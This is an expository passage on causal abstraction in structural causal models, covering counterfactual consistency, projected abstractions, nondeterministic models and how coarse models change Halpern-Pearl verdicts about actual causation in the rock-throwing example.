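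Whether this example refutes the conjecture depends on what counts as an intervention. To raise the sum without changing the difference, we have to add the same amount to both numbers. This shifts the numbers from their current values, while an intervention in Beckers and Halpern's sense sets variables to fixed values. The example therefore leaves the conjecture open for their interventions. Lorenz and Tull allow broader interventions that include such shifts, and they prove that a large class of these "distributed" abstractions is strong in their sense.

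### Agreement one question at a time

Xia and Bareinboim instead ask whether the two models give the same probability for a particular question. The question must concern whole cells, where a cell is the set of detailed values that share a coarse description, and the detailed model's probability must include every value in the cell. In their restaurant study, a meal containing only 5 grams of carbohydrate or only 5 grams of protein has 20 calories. The coarse model's probability of a 20-calorie meal should therefore equal the detailed model's total probability for all the combinations that come to 20 calories.

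A coarse model is Q-τ consistent with a detailed one if both give the same probability for a question Q. Q may concern observations, a single intervention, or several interventions in the same context. The coarse model is fully counterfactually consistent if the probabilities match for every question of the third type.

The example of a two-dose cancer drug shows how a model can be consistent on some questions but not others. Half of all patients are wealthy. A wealthy patient takes the first dose with probability 0.8 and, after taking it, takes the second with probability 0.8. A poor patient takes each dose with probability 0.2. Wealthy patients who take both doses recover with probability 0.9, and everyone else recovers with probability 0.1.

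In total, 34% of patients take both doses, 32% of them wealthy and 2% poor (as shares of the whole population). The recovery rate among them is

(0.32 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1) / 0.34 ≈ 0.853

If everybody took both doses, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

In Xia and Bareinboim's equations, counterfactuals also depend on a background condition that reverses the usual result for one patient in ten. These patients recover without the drug, but taking both doses prevents recovery in those who are wealthy.

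The coarse model has three background variables: whether the patient takes both doses, whether they would recover without them, and whether they would recover with them. Xia and Bareinboim treat the three as independent. We can keep the same equations and try two other distributions, one that makes the drug harmless and one that the context map induces.

| Takes both doses? | Without both doses | With both doses | Independent | Harmless drug | Induced |
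|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | recovers | recovers | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| yes | recovers | doesn't | 0.005 | 0 | 0.032 |
| yes | doesn't | recovers | 0.261 | 0.256 | 0.288 |
| yes | doesn't | doesn't | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| no | recovers | recovers | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.048 |
| no | recovers | doesn't | 0.010 | 0 | 0.018 |
| no | doesn't | recovers | 0.507 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| no | doesn't | doesn't | 0.087 | 0.450 | 0.432 |

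All three distributions reproduce what we would observe without intervening, but the independent one predicts a recovery rate of 0.853 if everybody took both doses. The other two predict the correct rate, 0.5, and match the detailed model under every intervention on whole cells.

Five percent of patients took both doses and didn't recover. Under the "harmless drug" distribution, none of them would have recovered without the drug. Under the induced distribution, 64% (0.032 / 0.050) would have, as in the detailed model. A trial could rule out the independent distribution, but it couldn't determine which of the other two to use to judge whether the drug was to blame in any one of these cases.

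Xia and Bareinboim give a simple way to build a coarse model that preserves counterfactuals, if one exists. They keep the detailed model's background variables and their probabilities and rewrite only the equations in coarse terms, so each detailed context serves as its own coarse context. In the drug example, the coarse model no longer has wealth as an explained variable, but it keeps the background variable that determines wealth, and that variable still affects recovery.

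They also connect their definition to constructive abstraction. A coarse model is fully counterfactually consistent with a detailed one if and only if we can replace each model with one with the same counterfactual probabilities, such that the new coarse model is a constructive τ-abstraction of the new detailed one.

The replacement is necessary because a context map has to cover every context, even one with probability zero. Suppose the detailed model of the hallway includes a context where lightning makes the lamp glow with both switches down, and gives it probability zero. The neighbour's model has no matching context, so there is no context map, although all the probabilities agree. Deleting the lightning context changes no probabilities and allows a context map to exist. Xia and Bareinboim consider the difference unimportant for anyone who needs only the probabilities.

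### Abstraction without equations

Many statisticians and social scientists work with potential outcomes, an approach associated with Donald Rubin. A potential-outcomes model lists what would happen to each individual under each treatment, without needing equations to generate the list. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) defines abstraction for these models as well as for structural ones. The definition requires τ to turn the joint distribution over all of the detailed model's potential outcomes into the coarse model's joint distribution, so counterfactual probabilities carry over by definition.

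In the main example, a detailed model distinguishes aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg, and a coarse model records only whether somebody took aspirin. The coarse model works if, for each person, all four doses would have the same result. Equal cure rates are not enough, since different doses could cure different people. Researchers who use potential outcomes often assume that versions of a treatment don't differ in this way, as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption.

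Without this assumption, a coarse model can have strange counterfactuals. Suppose a woman takes 300 mg of aspirin and still has a headache, but 600 mg would have cured it. Suppose also that the detailed list has an entry for giving her 600 mg but none for giving her 300 mg. Merging the doses then produces a coarse model in which she took aspirin and has a headache, but would have had no headache if she had taken aspirin.

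This breaks a rule called composition, which implies that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. Structural causal models always obey this rule, so no structural coarse model can match this list, and no context map to one can exist. If we add the missing entry for 300 mg, even a potential-outcomes model can't match the list, because it would have to include both a headache and no headache under the same intervention.

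Ibeling and Icard prove that every potential-outcomes model, including those that violate composition, is a constructive abstraction of some model that a structural causal model can represent. We can therefore always explain such a violation by supposing that the coarse variables have merged details that make a causal difference, as they did with the two doses of aspirin.

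## What happens to counterfactuals when the coarse model loses information or leaves things to chance?

Total cholesterol combines harmful LDL with protective HDL. Xia and Bareinboim build a small model in which each is either low (0) or high (1). People usually develop heart disease if their LDL is high and their HDL is low, and stay healthy otherwise. One person in ten has a background condition that reverses the outcome.

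| HDL | LDL | Total | LDL minus HDL | Outcome for nine in ten | Outcome for one in ten | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0 | 0 | healthy | ill | 0.1 |
| high | low | 1 | −1 | healthy | ill | 0.1 |
| low | high | 1 | 1 | ill | healthy | 0.9 |
| high | high | 2 | 0 | healthy | ill | 0.1 |

In the detailed model, a total cholesterol of 1 covers two states, one with a risk of 0.9 and the other with a risk of 0.1. A coarse model can give only one risk for that total, so it can't match both.

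The same problem affects judgments about individuals. Suppose Carol has high LDL and high HDL and is healthy. Would she have become ill if her total had been 1? She would have stayed healthy if only her LDL had been low, but she would have become ill if only her HDL had been low. For somebody with the background condition, the outcomes are reversed. In every context, the two ways of reaching a total of 1 lead to opposite outcomes, so the question has no single answer.

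Subtracting works better than adding. A difference of 0 also covers two states, but both lead to the same outcome in each context. Xia and Bareinboim call this choice somewhat unintuitive and note that it works because the model is so simple. If the levels were continuous, we would have to choose the groups more carefully.

### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim call the general requirement the abstract invariance condition. Take any two detailed states, v₁ and v₂, with the same coarse description. For every context u and every cell C, the equations for C must give the same coarse value whichever of the two states we feed into them:

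τ_C(f_C(v₁, u)) = τ_C(f_C(v₂, u)), whenever τ(v₁) = τ(v₂)

Here f_C stands for the equations of the variables in C, and τ_C is the part of τ that applies to C. Total cholesterol violates the condition, but the difference satisfies it. The neighbour's model of the hallway satisfies it too, because every way of having at least one switch up has the same effect on the lamp.

The condition has to hold in each context, so it isn't enough for two states to carry equal risks, because they could harm different people, as with the doses of aspirin.

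Before we check the condition, we have to substitute out any variables that the coarse model drops. In the example of the two-dose cancer drug, we replace wealth with the background variable that determines it, which makes wealth part of the context. The condition compares only states within the same context, so it doesn't compare two patients who differ only in wealth. Without the substitution, these patients would seem to violate the condition, because they have the same coarse description but don't take the doses equally often.

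They prove that a fully counterfactually consistent coarse model exists if and only if the detailed model, or another model with the same counterfactual probabilities, satisfies the condition. Replacing the detailed model deals with contexts that have probability zero, as in the lightning example.

The condition also explains why their method of rewriting a model's equations in coarse terms works. To write the equation for a cell, we take the coarse values of its causes, choose any detailed values that fit them, run the detailed equations and translate the result with τ. For a cholesterol difference of 0, we could choose two low levels or two high ones, and the condition guarantees that we get the same result either way. With total cholesterol, choosing high LDL would give a different equation from choosing high HDL.

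The result also holds for a harder question, whether diet, which the model also includes, affects a person's outcome. A poor diet usually raises both kinds of cholesterol and a good diet lowers both, but each kind independently responds the opposite way in a tenth of people. In 18% of people, one kind responds normally and the other doesn't. These people have exactly one high level whatever they eat, and their diet determines which one it is. Half of them would become ill only on a poor diet, and the other half only on a good diet. These effects cancel out, so the risk is 17.2% on either diet, and a trial would suggest that diet is irrelevant. The coarse model based on the difference has the same contexts as the detailed one, so it correctly implies that diet determines the outcome for 18% of people.

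### Averaging over the possibilities

The abstract invariance condition is hard to satisfy in practice. Any method that compresses data discards information, and the condition fails if some of that information affects a later variable. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) therefore defines projected abstractions, which don't need the condition.

In an insurance example, two companies each sell three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. Both companies approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% under plan 2.

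| | Plan 1 (cheap) | Plan 2 (cheap) | Plan 3 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of company 1's sales | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of company 2's sales | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Claims approved | 90% | 10% | 90% |

A coarse model that records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive violates the condition, because the two cheap plans have very different approval rates. A projected abstraction splits the plan into a visible part (cheap or expensive) and a hidden part (which of the two cheap plans it is), and treats the hidden part as a background variable.

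An intervention on the visible part then corresponds to a mixture of detailed interventions. Xia and Bareinboim weight each detailed version by how probable it is, given the coarse value and the causes of the variable. Of the cheap plans that company 1 sells, 80% are plan 1 and 20% are plan 2. If one of its clients had a cheap plan, the probability that the company would approve a claim is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

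For a client of company 2 the weights are reversed, and the probability is 0.26.

Xia and Bareinboim's theorem covers every counterfactual question we can ask in coarse terms. If we read each coarse intervention as its mixture, the coarse and detailed models give the same probability. But this changes what the question means. "If she had had a cheap plan" becomes "if her company had given her one of its cheap plans, chosen in the usual proportions". No actual plan has an approval rate of 74%. The answer for one client also depends on what the company sells to other people, so it could change even if her circumstances and the terms of every plan stayed the same.

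The coarse model also gains a causal arrow from company to approval. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, switching companies while holding the plan fixed at "cheap" lowers the probability of approval from 0.74 to 0.26. Xia and Bareinboim therefore add the arrow and show that the coarse diagram can have false implications without it.

To get individual cases right, the hidden part must have the right proportions and also respond to diet as each person's actual cholesterol does. If we apply the same weighting to total cholesterol, the mixture for a total of 1 is half high LDL and half high HDL on either diet, which gives a risk of 0.5. Suppose we draw the hidden part once for each person, with these probabilities, and keep it fixed when we change the person's diet. The resulting model has the correct risk of 17.2% on both diets. But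 the 18% of people for whom diet decides the outcome have a total of 1 on either diet, so in this model nothing about them changes when they eat differently. The model would wrongly imply that diet never makes a difference to anybody.

### Versions of treatment

Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. A person could weigh 20 kilograms less because of exercise, surgery or cancer, so the question of how long they would have lived at a lower weight is unclear.

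An observational study of such a variable estimates a mixture, even if the researchers don't intend it to. Suppose 80% of people with a total cholesterol of 1 have the harmful kind in one town, and only 20% do in another. With the risks in the table, researchers would find heart disease in 74% of this group in the first town and 26% in the second. Each study would be right about its own town, but the results would seem to contradict each other, as the early cholesterol studies did.

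Versions of treatment can also violate an assumption called consistency, which is different from consistency between two models. The assumption is that if somebody took a treatment, what would have happened to them if they took it is what did happen. The merged doses of aspirin violated it. Beckers notes that researchers who use potential outcomes regard consistency as an assumption that needs justification, while Pearl regards it as a theorem. It is a theorem for structural causal models, but somebody still has to show that such a model fits the case.

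Another approach is to read "if her total had been 1" as "if either her HDL or her LDL had been high, but not both". According to Beckers, Pearl studied these either-or interventions in 2017 and concluded that precise answers require ad hoc metaphysical assumptions. Xia and Bareinboim's weighting is one such assumption. It is natural for predicting what will happen if a company moves its clients to cheap plans, but less so for judging how a cheap plan would have affected one client if we could find out which plan she would have received.

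### Pearl and Dawid on chance

Somebody could look up which cheap plan a client has. But a coarse model can also contain probabilities that no further fact would remove, which makes the meaning of a counterfactual less clear.

Pearl's account assumes that every counterfactual has a definite answer, although we may not be able to discover it. Suppose 70% of patients die with a treatment and 50% die without it. On Pearl's view, these figures reflect our ignorance of the patients' physiology, their history, the details of the treatment and so on. If we knew all of this, we could say whether each patient would live or die under either option. Pearl represents the missing information with a response variable, which assigns each patient to one of the four types we met earlier, such as those the treatment saves.

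Mathematically, we can always add a response variable, but Philip Dawid asks what it stands for. If it stands for real attributes of the patient, anybody who measured those attributes could predict the outcome of either option without error. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez consider this a very strong assumption of determinism and a strange foundation for a general theory of causation. Dawid and Stephen Senn add that this assumption is hard to reconcile with events that affect the patient after the treatment. If the response variable is only a label, the four types are part of our notation and don't describe the patient. Dawid concludes that the counterfactuals are then meaningless, and that doctors should decide using only the probabilities of what will happen under each option.

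This would seriously limit the moral judgments we could make. We could still say that a doctor took an unreasonable risk, but not that the patient would have lived if the doctor had acted differently.

### Equations with more than one outcome

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2024) allows an equation to have several possible outcomes. Beckers agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't invent variables to make a model deterministic, but agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals still have meaning. Suppose a disease always kills untreated patients, while treated patients may live or die. One patient went without treatment and died. On Pearl's account, either "she would have lived with treatment" or "she would have died with treatment" is true. In Beckers's model neither statement is true, because with treatment she might have lived and she might have died.

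Beckers also needs a rule for using what actually happened. If a variable's causes have the same values in the imagined case as in the actual one, the variable keeps its actual value. If they differ, it can take any value the new causes allow. The rule preserves consistency: if somebody tossed a coin and it landed heads, then it would have landed heads if they had tossed it. Beckers counts this as an advantage over a similar logic by Fausto Barbero, in which consistency can fail.

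With probabilities added, the rule gives exact answers. Let p be the probability of death with the treatment and q the probability without it. If a patient had the treatment and died, the probability that she would have lived without it is 1 − q. The share of patients who would die with the treatment and live without it is p(1 − q).

The rule applies only if the model's variables are realistic and the model is causally complete. Variables are realistic if they stand for real properties and every combination of their values makes sense. A model is causally complete if it leaves out no causes that bear on the outcome. In the two-coin example, p and q are both 1/2, so a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment with probability 1/2. But if there is a hidden trait, a model that omits it is incomplete. We have to add the trait, and the answer becomes 0 or 1, as in models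 A and B. Beckers suggests that we can most often establish completeness for systems we have built ourselves, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

### Russian roulette

Beckers takes another example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. A player in Russian roulette must use one of two guns, one with six chambers and the other with seven. Each gun holds a single bullet, and the player spins the cylinder before firing. Suppose a coin toss selects the gun with six chambers, and the shot is fatal. Would the player have survived with the other gun?

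In a game of Russian roulette, the chance of death is 1/6 with the first gun and 1/7 with the second. Suppose a player dies with the first gun, and we want the probability that they would have survived with the second. If we know only the two chances of death, Tian and Pearl's bounds put this probability between 1/7 and 1. It is 1/7 if everyone who would die with the second gun would also die with the first, and 1 if nobody would die with both. On Beckers's account it is 6/7, because using the second gun would have meant a separate spin, with a 6/7 chance of survival.

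Here 6/7 seems clearly right. Someone who follows Pearl can get the same answer by assuming that the two spins are independent. Beckers proves that for every nondeterministic model of the kind he considers, exactly one distribution over Pearl's response variables gives the same counterfactual probabilities as his own account. In that distribution, outcomes under different values of a variable's causes are independent of each other. The two accounts disagree about the other distributions. Pearl's account allows that any of them could be true of the players, while Beckers holds that they contain dependencies that correspond to nothing real if the model is complete.

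Several other proposals lead to the same result. Beckers proves that his new account, built from potential outcomes, is equivalent to one by Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern. Dawid had suggested the same independence assumption in 2000, for cases where we know all the relevant causes.

The new account also agrees with Beckers's earlier one on questions about a single intervention, and on the standard measures of whether a cause was necessary or sufficient. It differs on some questions that combine several counterfactuals. For an untreated patient who died, the probability that she would have lived with the treatment and would also have died with it is 0 on the new account but p(1 − p) on the earlier one, which makes an independent draw for each half of the question.

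Beckers's answers are exact, but they depend on more than the probabilities. Suppose both guns have six chambers. Choosing a different gun doesn't change the chance of death, but it would have meant a separate spin, so a player who died would have survived with the other gun with probability 5/6. Now suppose there is only one gun, and the player chooses which hand to hold it in. The chance of death is again 1/6 either way, but if the choice of hand has no effect on the spin or the shot, a player who died would also have died using the other hand. The answers differ because, in Beckers's framework, the causal diagram has an arrow from the choice to the death in the first case but not in the second. We couldn't learn whether to draw that arrow from any experiment on choices and deaths. We know only because we know how guns work, just as we knew how the lamp was wired.

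### Chance that comes from coarse variables

Beckers argues that choosing coarse variables can produce probabilities of this kind even if the world is deterministic. Suppose a gene comes in three versions, a, b and c, and people with the same version don't differ in any other way. A coarse model records only whether somebody has version a. If they don't, and versions b and c have different effects, the model can give only probabilities for what happens next.

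Pearl's remedy would be to add a hidden variable that records which of the other two versions the person has. In a realistic model, though, every combination of values must make sense, including version a with the hidden variable at "b" and version a with it at "c". These would be two different ways of having version a, and we assumed that there is only one. We could replace the coarse variable with the full gene, but if we keep the coarse variable, we can't restore determinism by adding a realistic one.

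An obvious reply is to choose better variables. If a model of a pool table records only whether the cue ball hit two other balls, learning that one of them went into a pocket tells us something about the other. Recording the cue ball's exact momentum removes this connection. Beckers accepts that finer variables can help, but objects that the only criterion anyone has for when variables are good enough is that they give the desired result.

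Beckers considers generalising causal abstraction so that a deterministic detailed model can have a non-deterministic coarse one. We would then answer counterfactual questions about the coarse model by translating them into the detailed model. This can give a different answer from the independence rule. To extend the gene example, suppose the gene has three versions, each carried by a third of patients. Those with version a always live, those with version b die only if they have a certain treatment, and those with version c die only if they don't.

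| Gene | Coarse description | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | lives | lives |
| b | not a | dies | lives |
| c | not a | lives | dies |

A patient without version a had the treatment and died. In the detailed model she must have version b, so she would certainly have lived without the treatment. In the coarse model, half of patients without version a die with the treatment and half die without it. If we treat this model as complete and apply the independence rule, the probability that she would have lived without the treatment is only 1/2. The coarse model leaves out the connection between a patient's outcome with the treatment and her outcome without it. The independence rule makes the coarse model's counterfactuals precise, but doesn't ensure that they agree with the detailed model's.

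Translating back would give the right answer here, but Beckers leaves that approach for future work. One obstacle is that, as with cholesterol, we need probabilities for the different detailed ways of setting a coarse variable. The method also requires a deterministic detailed model, which may not exist.

In other cases, a suitable detailed model exists but we have no abstraction map. Beckers lists "civil war", "inflation", "being grateful" and "acting like an idiot" as examples. These can all be causes, but nobody has decided which microscopic states count as instances of them, and the boundary often depends on circumstances outside the model. Until somebody draws that boundary, a question such as whether someone would have helped if he had been grateful has no definite translation into the detailed model.

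## Can the answer to "who caused it" change when every coarse counterfactual is preserved?

The detailed and coarse models can give different causes for an outcome even when every coarse question has a definite translation and a context map makes the two models' answers match. Most recent definitions of causation use counterfactuals, yet this can happen even under the strictest definition of abstraction that Beckers and Halpern propose.

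The simplest counterfactual definition of causation is the but-for test, which courts use. Under this test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) uses a well-known story to show how the test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers hadn't, and the test therefore doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause.

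Most people say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. But both throws fail the but-for test, because the bottle would still have shattered if either of them had thrown alone. Ann's switch failed the same test in the hallway on Tuesday because Ben's was also up. The cases differ in that Ann's and Ben's switches played the same role, while only Suzy's rock hit the bottle.

### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

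Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 and updated it in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). Halpern's 2015 paper simplified it again, and this last version is known as the modified definition. It is always relative to a model and a context. One or more events, written X = x, are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both happened.
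- **AC2.** There is a set W of other explained variables, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2 by itself.

The set W is the witness. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so any single event that passes it is an actual cause. If W contains some variables, AC2 is a but-for test with those variables held at their actual values. AC3 removes irrelevant additions. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also meet AC1 and AC2, but AC3 excludes the sneeze.

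Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give a reason to hold facts fixed besides getting the right answer about Suzy. In their example, an applicant's gender affects a loan decision in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To find the effect through salary alone, we change gender and hold perceived reliability at its actual value. AC2 uses the same method to separate what happened along one causal path from what happened along another.

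The earlier versions also let the variables in W take values they didn't have, but they require X = x to be enough for the outcome under those values, even if we put other variables back to their actual values. This matters in cases like the one in *Causes and Explanations* where two arsonists each drop a match and either match would burn down the forest. The 2005 version makes each match a cause, because it lets us suppose that the other wasn't dropped. Under the modified definition, the two matches together are the cause, and each is only part of a cause. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier versions.

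### Whose rock hit the bottle?

To apply the definition to the rocks, Halpern uses a model with five explained variables, each 0 or 1. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. The context determines who throws, and the other equations are:

SH = ST
BH = BT and not SH
BS = SH or BH

The equation for BH builds in the fact that Suzy's rock arrives first. Here is what the model implies for the morning when both children throw:

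| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows that Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Billy's rock didn't in fact hit the bottle, so we may hold BH at 0. If Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock had still missed, the bottle would have stayed intact.

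Billy's throw has no such witness. Changing his throw would save the bottle only if SH were 0. But SH was actually 1, so we can't hold it at 0, and if we leave it alone it stays at 1 because Suzy throws. The bottle therefore shatters whichever variables we hold fixed.

The earlier versions give the same two verdicts. They let us suppose that Suzy didn't throw, in which case whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw. But they also require the bottle to shatter when Billy throws and BH is set back to its actual value of 0, and the bottle doesn't shatter then.

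*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that provably finds every actual cause in a model. For the shattered bottle, it finds two, Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit. Changing both throws would also have saved the bottle, but AC3 rules out the pair because Suzy's throw is a cause by itself.

### Counting the hits

Now suppose a coarse model records who threw, whether the bottle shattered, and how many rocks hit it. The variable H, the number of hits, can be 0, 1 or 2. The abstraction map keeps ST, BT and BS as they are and adds up the two hits:

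τ(st, bt, sh, bh, bs) = (st, bt, sh + bh, bs)

The coarse equations are H = max(ST, BT), and BS = 1 when H is at least 1. Both throws are still in the model. A throw left out of the model could not be a cause, because only explained variables can be causes under these definitions.

This is a constructive abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's strict sense, which Lorenz and Tull describe as perhaps the paradigmatic kind of causal abstraction.

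Each coarse variable needs its own cell of detailed variables. The cells are {ST}, {BT}, {SH, BH} and {BS}. They don't overlap, and no detailed variable is left over.

Every coarse state must also be the translation of some detailed state. This condition holds because ST, BT and BS can take any values and the two hits can add up to 0, 1 or 2. A total of 2 counts even though it never occurs without an intervention, because τ is defined on every combination of values, including those the equations rule out.

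Next we need the intervention map that τ determines. A detailed intervention has a match only if it either fixes a coarse variable completely or leaves it free to take any value. For ST, BT and BS this is simple, because the detailed and coarse variables are the same. For the hits, there are these possibilities:

| Detailed intervention | Possible numbers of hits | Coarse match |
|---|---|---|
| leave SH and BH alone | 0, 1, 2 | leave H alone |
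| set only SH or only BH to 0 | 0, 1 | none |
| set only SH or only BH to 1 | 1, 2 | none |
| set both to 0 | 0 | set H to 0 |
| set one to 1 and the other to 0 | 1 | set H to 1 |
| set both to 1 | 2 | set H to 2 |

Every value of H appears in the right-hand column, and we can combine these interventions with any settings of ST, BT and BS. So every possible coarse intervention matches at least one detailed intervention, as a strong abstraction requires.

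Finally, we need a context map under which the models agree for every detailed intervention that has a match. The two models have the same four contexts, one for each combination of throws, so we can map each context to itself. If we leave the hits alone, the detailed equations give

SH + BH = ST + BT × (1 − ST)

which is 1 if anybody throws and 0 otherwise, the same as max(ST, BT). This is true whether the throws come from the context or from an intervention. If we set the hits ourselves, the detailed bottle shatters when at least one of them is 1, which is when H is at least 1. In particular, both ways of setting H to 1 have the same effect. And if we set BS, it has the value we chose in both models. The coarse model therefore passes every part of the definition.

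The check would fail if H couldn't be 2. Suppose H recorded only whether any rock hit. Setting SH to 0 would then leave both values of H possible, so its match would be to do nothing. But on a morning when only Suzy throws, setting SH to 0 saves the bottle, while doing nothing lets it break. With three values, setting SH to 0 rules out two hits but leaves zero and one possible, so it has no match and the definition ignores it.

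### Two children on a par

Because there is a context map, every counterfactual stated in terms of throws, the number of hits and the bottle has the same truth value in both models in every context, but the answer to who broke the bottle differs between them.

When both children throw, the coarse model has ST = 1, BT = 1, H = 1 and BS = 1. To test Suzy's throw under the modified definition, we set ST to 0 and look for a witness. If we hold BT at 1, or hold nothing, Billy's throw keeps H at 1 and the bottle shatters. It also shatters if we hold H at 1, and holding BS at 1 can't help. There is no witness, so Suzy's throw alone is not a cause, and by the same argument neither is Billy's.

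If we change both throws, H drops to 0 and the bottle survives. The pair of throws is therefore an actual cause, and each throw is part of a cause. But in the detailed model, Billy's throw isn't part of any cause.

Under the earlier versions, each throw is a cause by itself. If Billy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle shattered would depend on Suzy's throw. Her throw is enough to shatter it, and resetting H to its actual value of 1 doesn't change that. Billy's throw passes the same test because the coarse model has no variable showing that his rock missed.

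| Model | Definition | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | modified | cause | not a cause |
| Detailed | earlier versions | cause | not a cause |
| Coarse | modified | only part of a cause | only part of a cause |
| Coarse | earlier versions | cause | cause |

So the modified definition no longer identifies Suzy's throw as a cause, while the earlier versions now count Billy's throw as one.

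No definition of causation can fix this if we apply it only to the coarse model. Suppose a third background variable determines whose rock arrives first when both children throw. On Monday it is Suzy's and on Thursday it is Billy's. Halpern notes that letting the context decide this doesn't affect the analysis, so in the detailed model Suzy's throw is the cause on Monday and Billy's is on Thursday. The number of hits is still max(ST, BT) on both days, and the coarse model is still a constructive abstraction. But the context map sends both days to the same coarse context, so any definition we apply there must give them the same verdict, just as any rule about Ann had to for Tuesday and Wednesday in the hallway.

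### Leaving out the hits

A simpler coarse model drops SH and BH and keeps only ST, BT and BS, with the equation BS = ST or BT. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, calls this the naive model. The children are still symmetric in it, for the same reasons as in the model that counts hits. Under the modified definition, the pair of throws is the cause, while under the earlier versions each throw is a cause.

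The naive model also preserves every counterfactual about the variables it keeps. Halpern shows this using conservative extensions. A larger model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if it has the same contexts, includes all the smaller model's variables, and gives each of them the same value as the smaller model does whenever we set all the smaller model's other variables. The detailed rock-throwing model meets this definition. If we set the two throws, its equations make the bottle variable BS equal to ST or (BT and not ST), which is equivalent to ST or BT, as in the naive model. The throws depend only on the context in both models.

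This check covers only interventions that set all the retained variables but one. Halpern proves that it is enough to establish agreement under the others. His proof goes through the retained variables in causal order. If the models agree about all the earlier variables under some intervention, the next variable has the same inputs in both models, so it takes the same value. Repeating this step shows that the models agree about every retained variable under every intervention on retained variables, in every context. They therefore also agree about any statement that combines such counterfactuals.

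But the naive model isn't a strong abstraction, and so it isn't a constructive one either. Setting SH to 0 still leaves ST, BT and BS free to take any values, so τ matches this intervention with doing nothing. When only Suzy throws, setting SH to 0 keeps the bottle intact, but doing nothing in the naive model lets her throw shatter it. The neighbour's model of the hallway failed for the same reason, with Ann's switch in place of Suzy's hit.

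The naive model is still a τ-abstraction if we permit only interventions on the throws and the bottle. Some later definitions make this restriction automatically. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers only interventions on whole cells and lets some detailed variables have no coarse counterpart. The naive model is an acceptable abstraction by that definition. It fails Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition, but the model that counts hits satisfies that definition and loses the same verdict about Suzy.

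### Losing the witness

The claim that Suzy's throw was an actual cause means that a certain counterfactual is true for some witness, and the possible witnesses are sets of variables in the model we are using. The claim is therefore not a counterfactual about the throws and the bottle, and changing the variables changes what it means, even if every counterfactual that both models can express keeps its truth value.

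In the detailed model, we can test whether Suzy's throw was a cause by holding any combination of BT, SH and BH at their actual values. Leaving aside the bottle itself, that gives eight possible witness sets. Two of them, BH alone and BH with BT, show that her throw was a cause. The model that counts hits has four possible sets, the combinations of BT and H, and the naive model has two, BT alone and the empty set. None of these six sets shows that her throw was a cause.

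Both successful witnesses rely on the counterfactual that the bottle would have stayed intact if Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock had still missed. This counterfactual has no translation in the model that counts hits, because no intervention there corresponds to setting BH alone. In the naive model, its antecedent translates to "if Suzy hadn't thrown", but the bottle would then have shattered.

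Halpern says that under the modified definition, some variable's actual value must demonstrate the causality. BH's actual value, 0, does this because it would have been 1 if Billy's rock had broken the bottle. H would be 1 whichever rock hit, so holding it fixed preserves the fact that a rock hit the bottle but not the fact that it was Suzy's.

Losing variables can also turn a non-cause into a cause under the earlier versions. Those versions use the actual values of other variables to rule out candidates, and BH = 0 ruled out Billy's throw. Without BH, his throw counts as a cause.

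*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) describes the change in terms of causal paths. In the naive model, there is one path from each throw to the bottle. Adding SH and BH creates a third path, from Suzy's throw through her hit to Billy's miss and on to the bottle. Along this path, Suzy's rock prevents Billy's from hitting. Merging SH and BH into H hides this path inside a single variable.

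Halpern and Pass make the dependence on witnesses explicit. In their generalised definition, an event is a cause only relative to a separately specified list of facts that we may hold fixed. If the list contains the same kind of facts as AC2, their definition gives the same verdicts as the modified one. But suppose we add the fact that at least one of the two rocks missed, which is true because Billy's did. On one reading of counterfactuals that Halpern and Pass consider, we can now imagine that Billy didn't throw and that this fact held because both rocks missed. The bottle would then have stayed intact, so Billy's throw becomes a cause. A longer list can therefore add causes that most people would reject.

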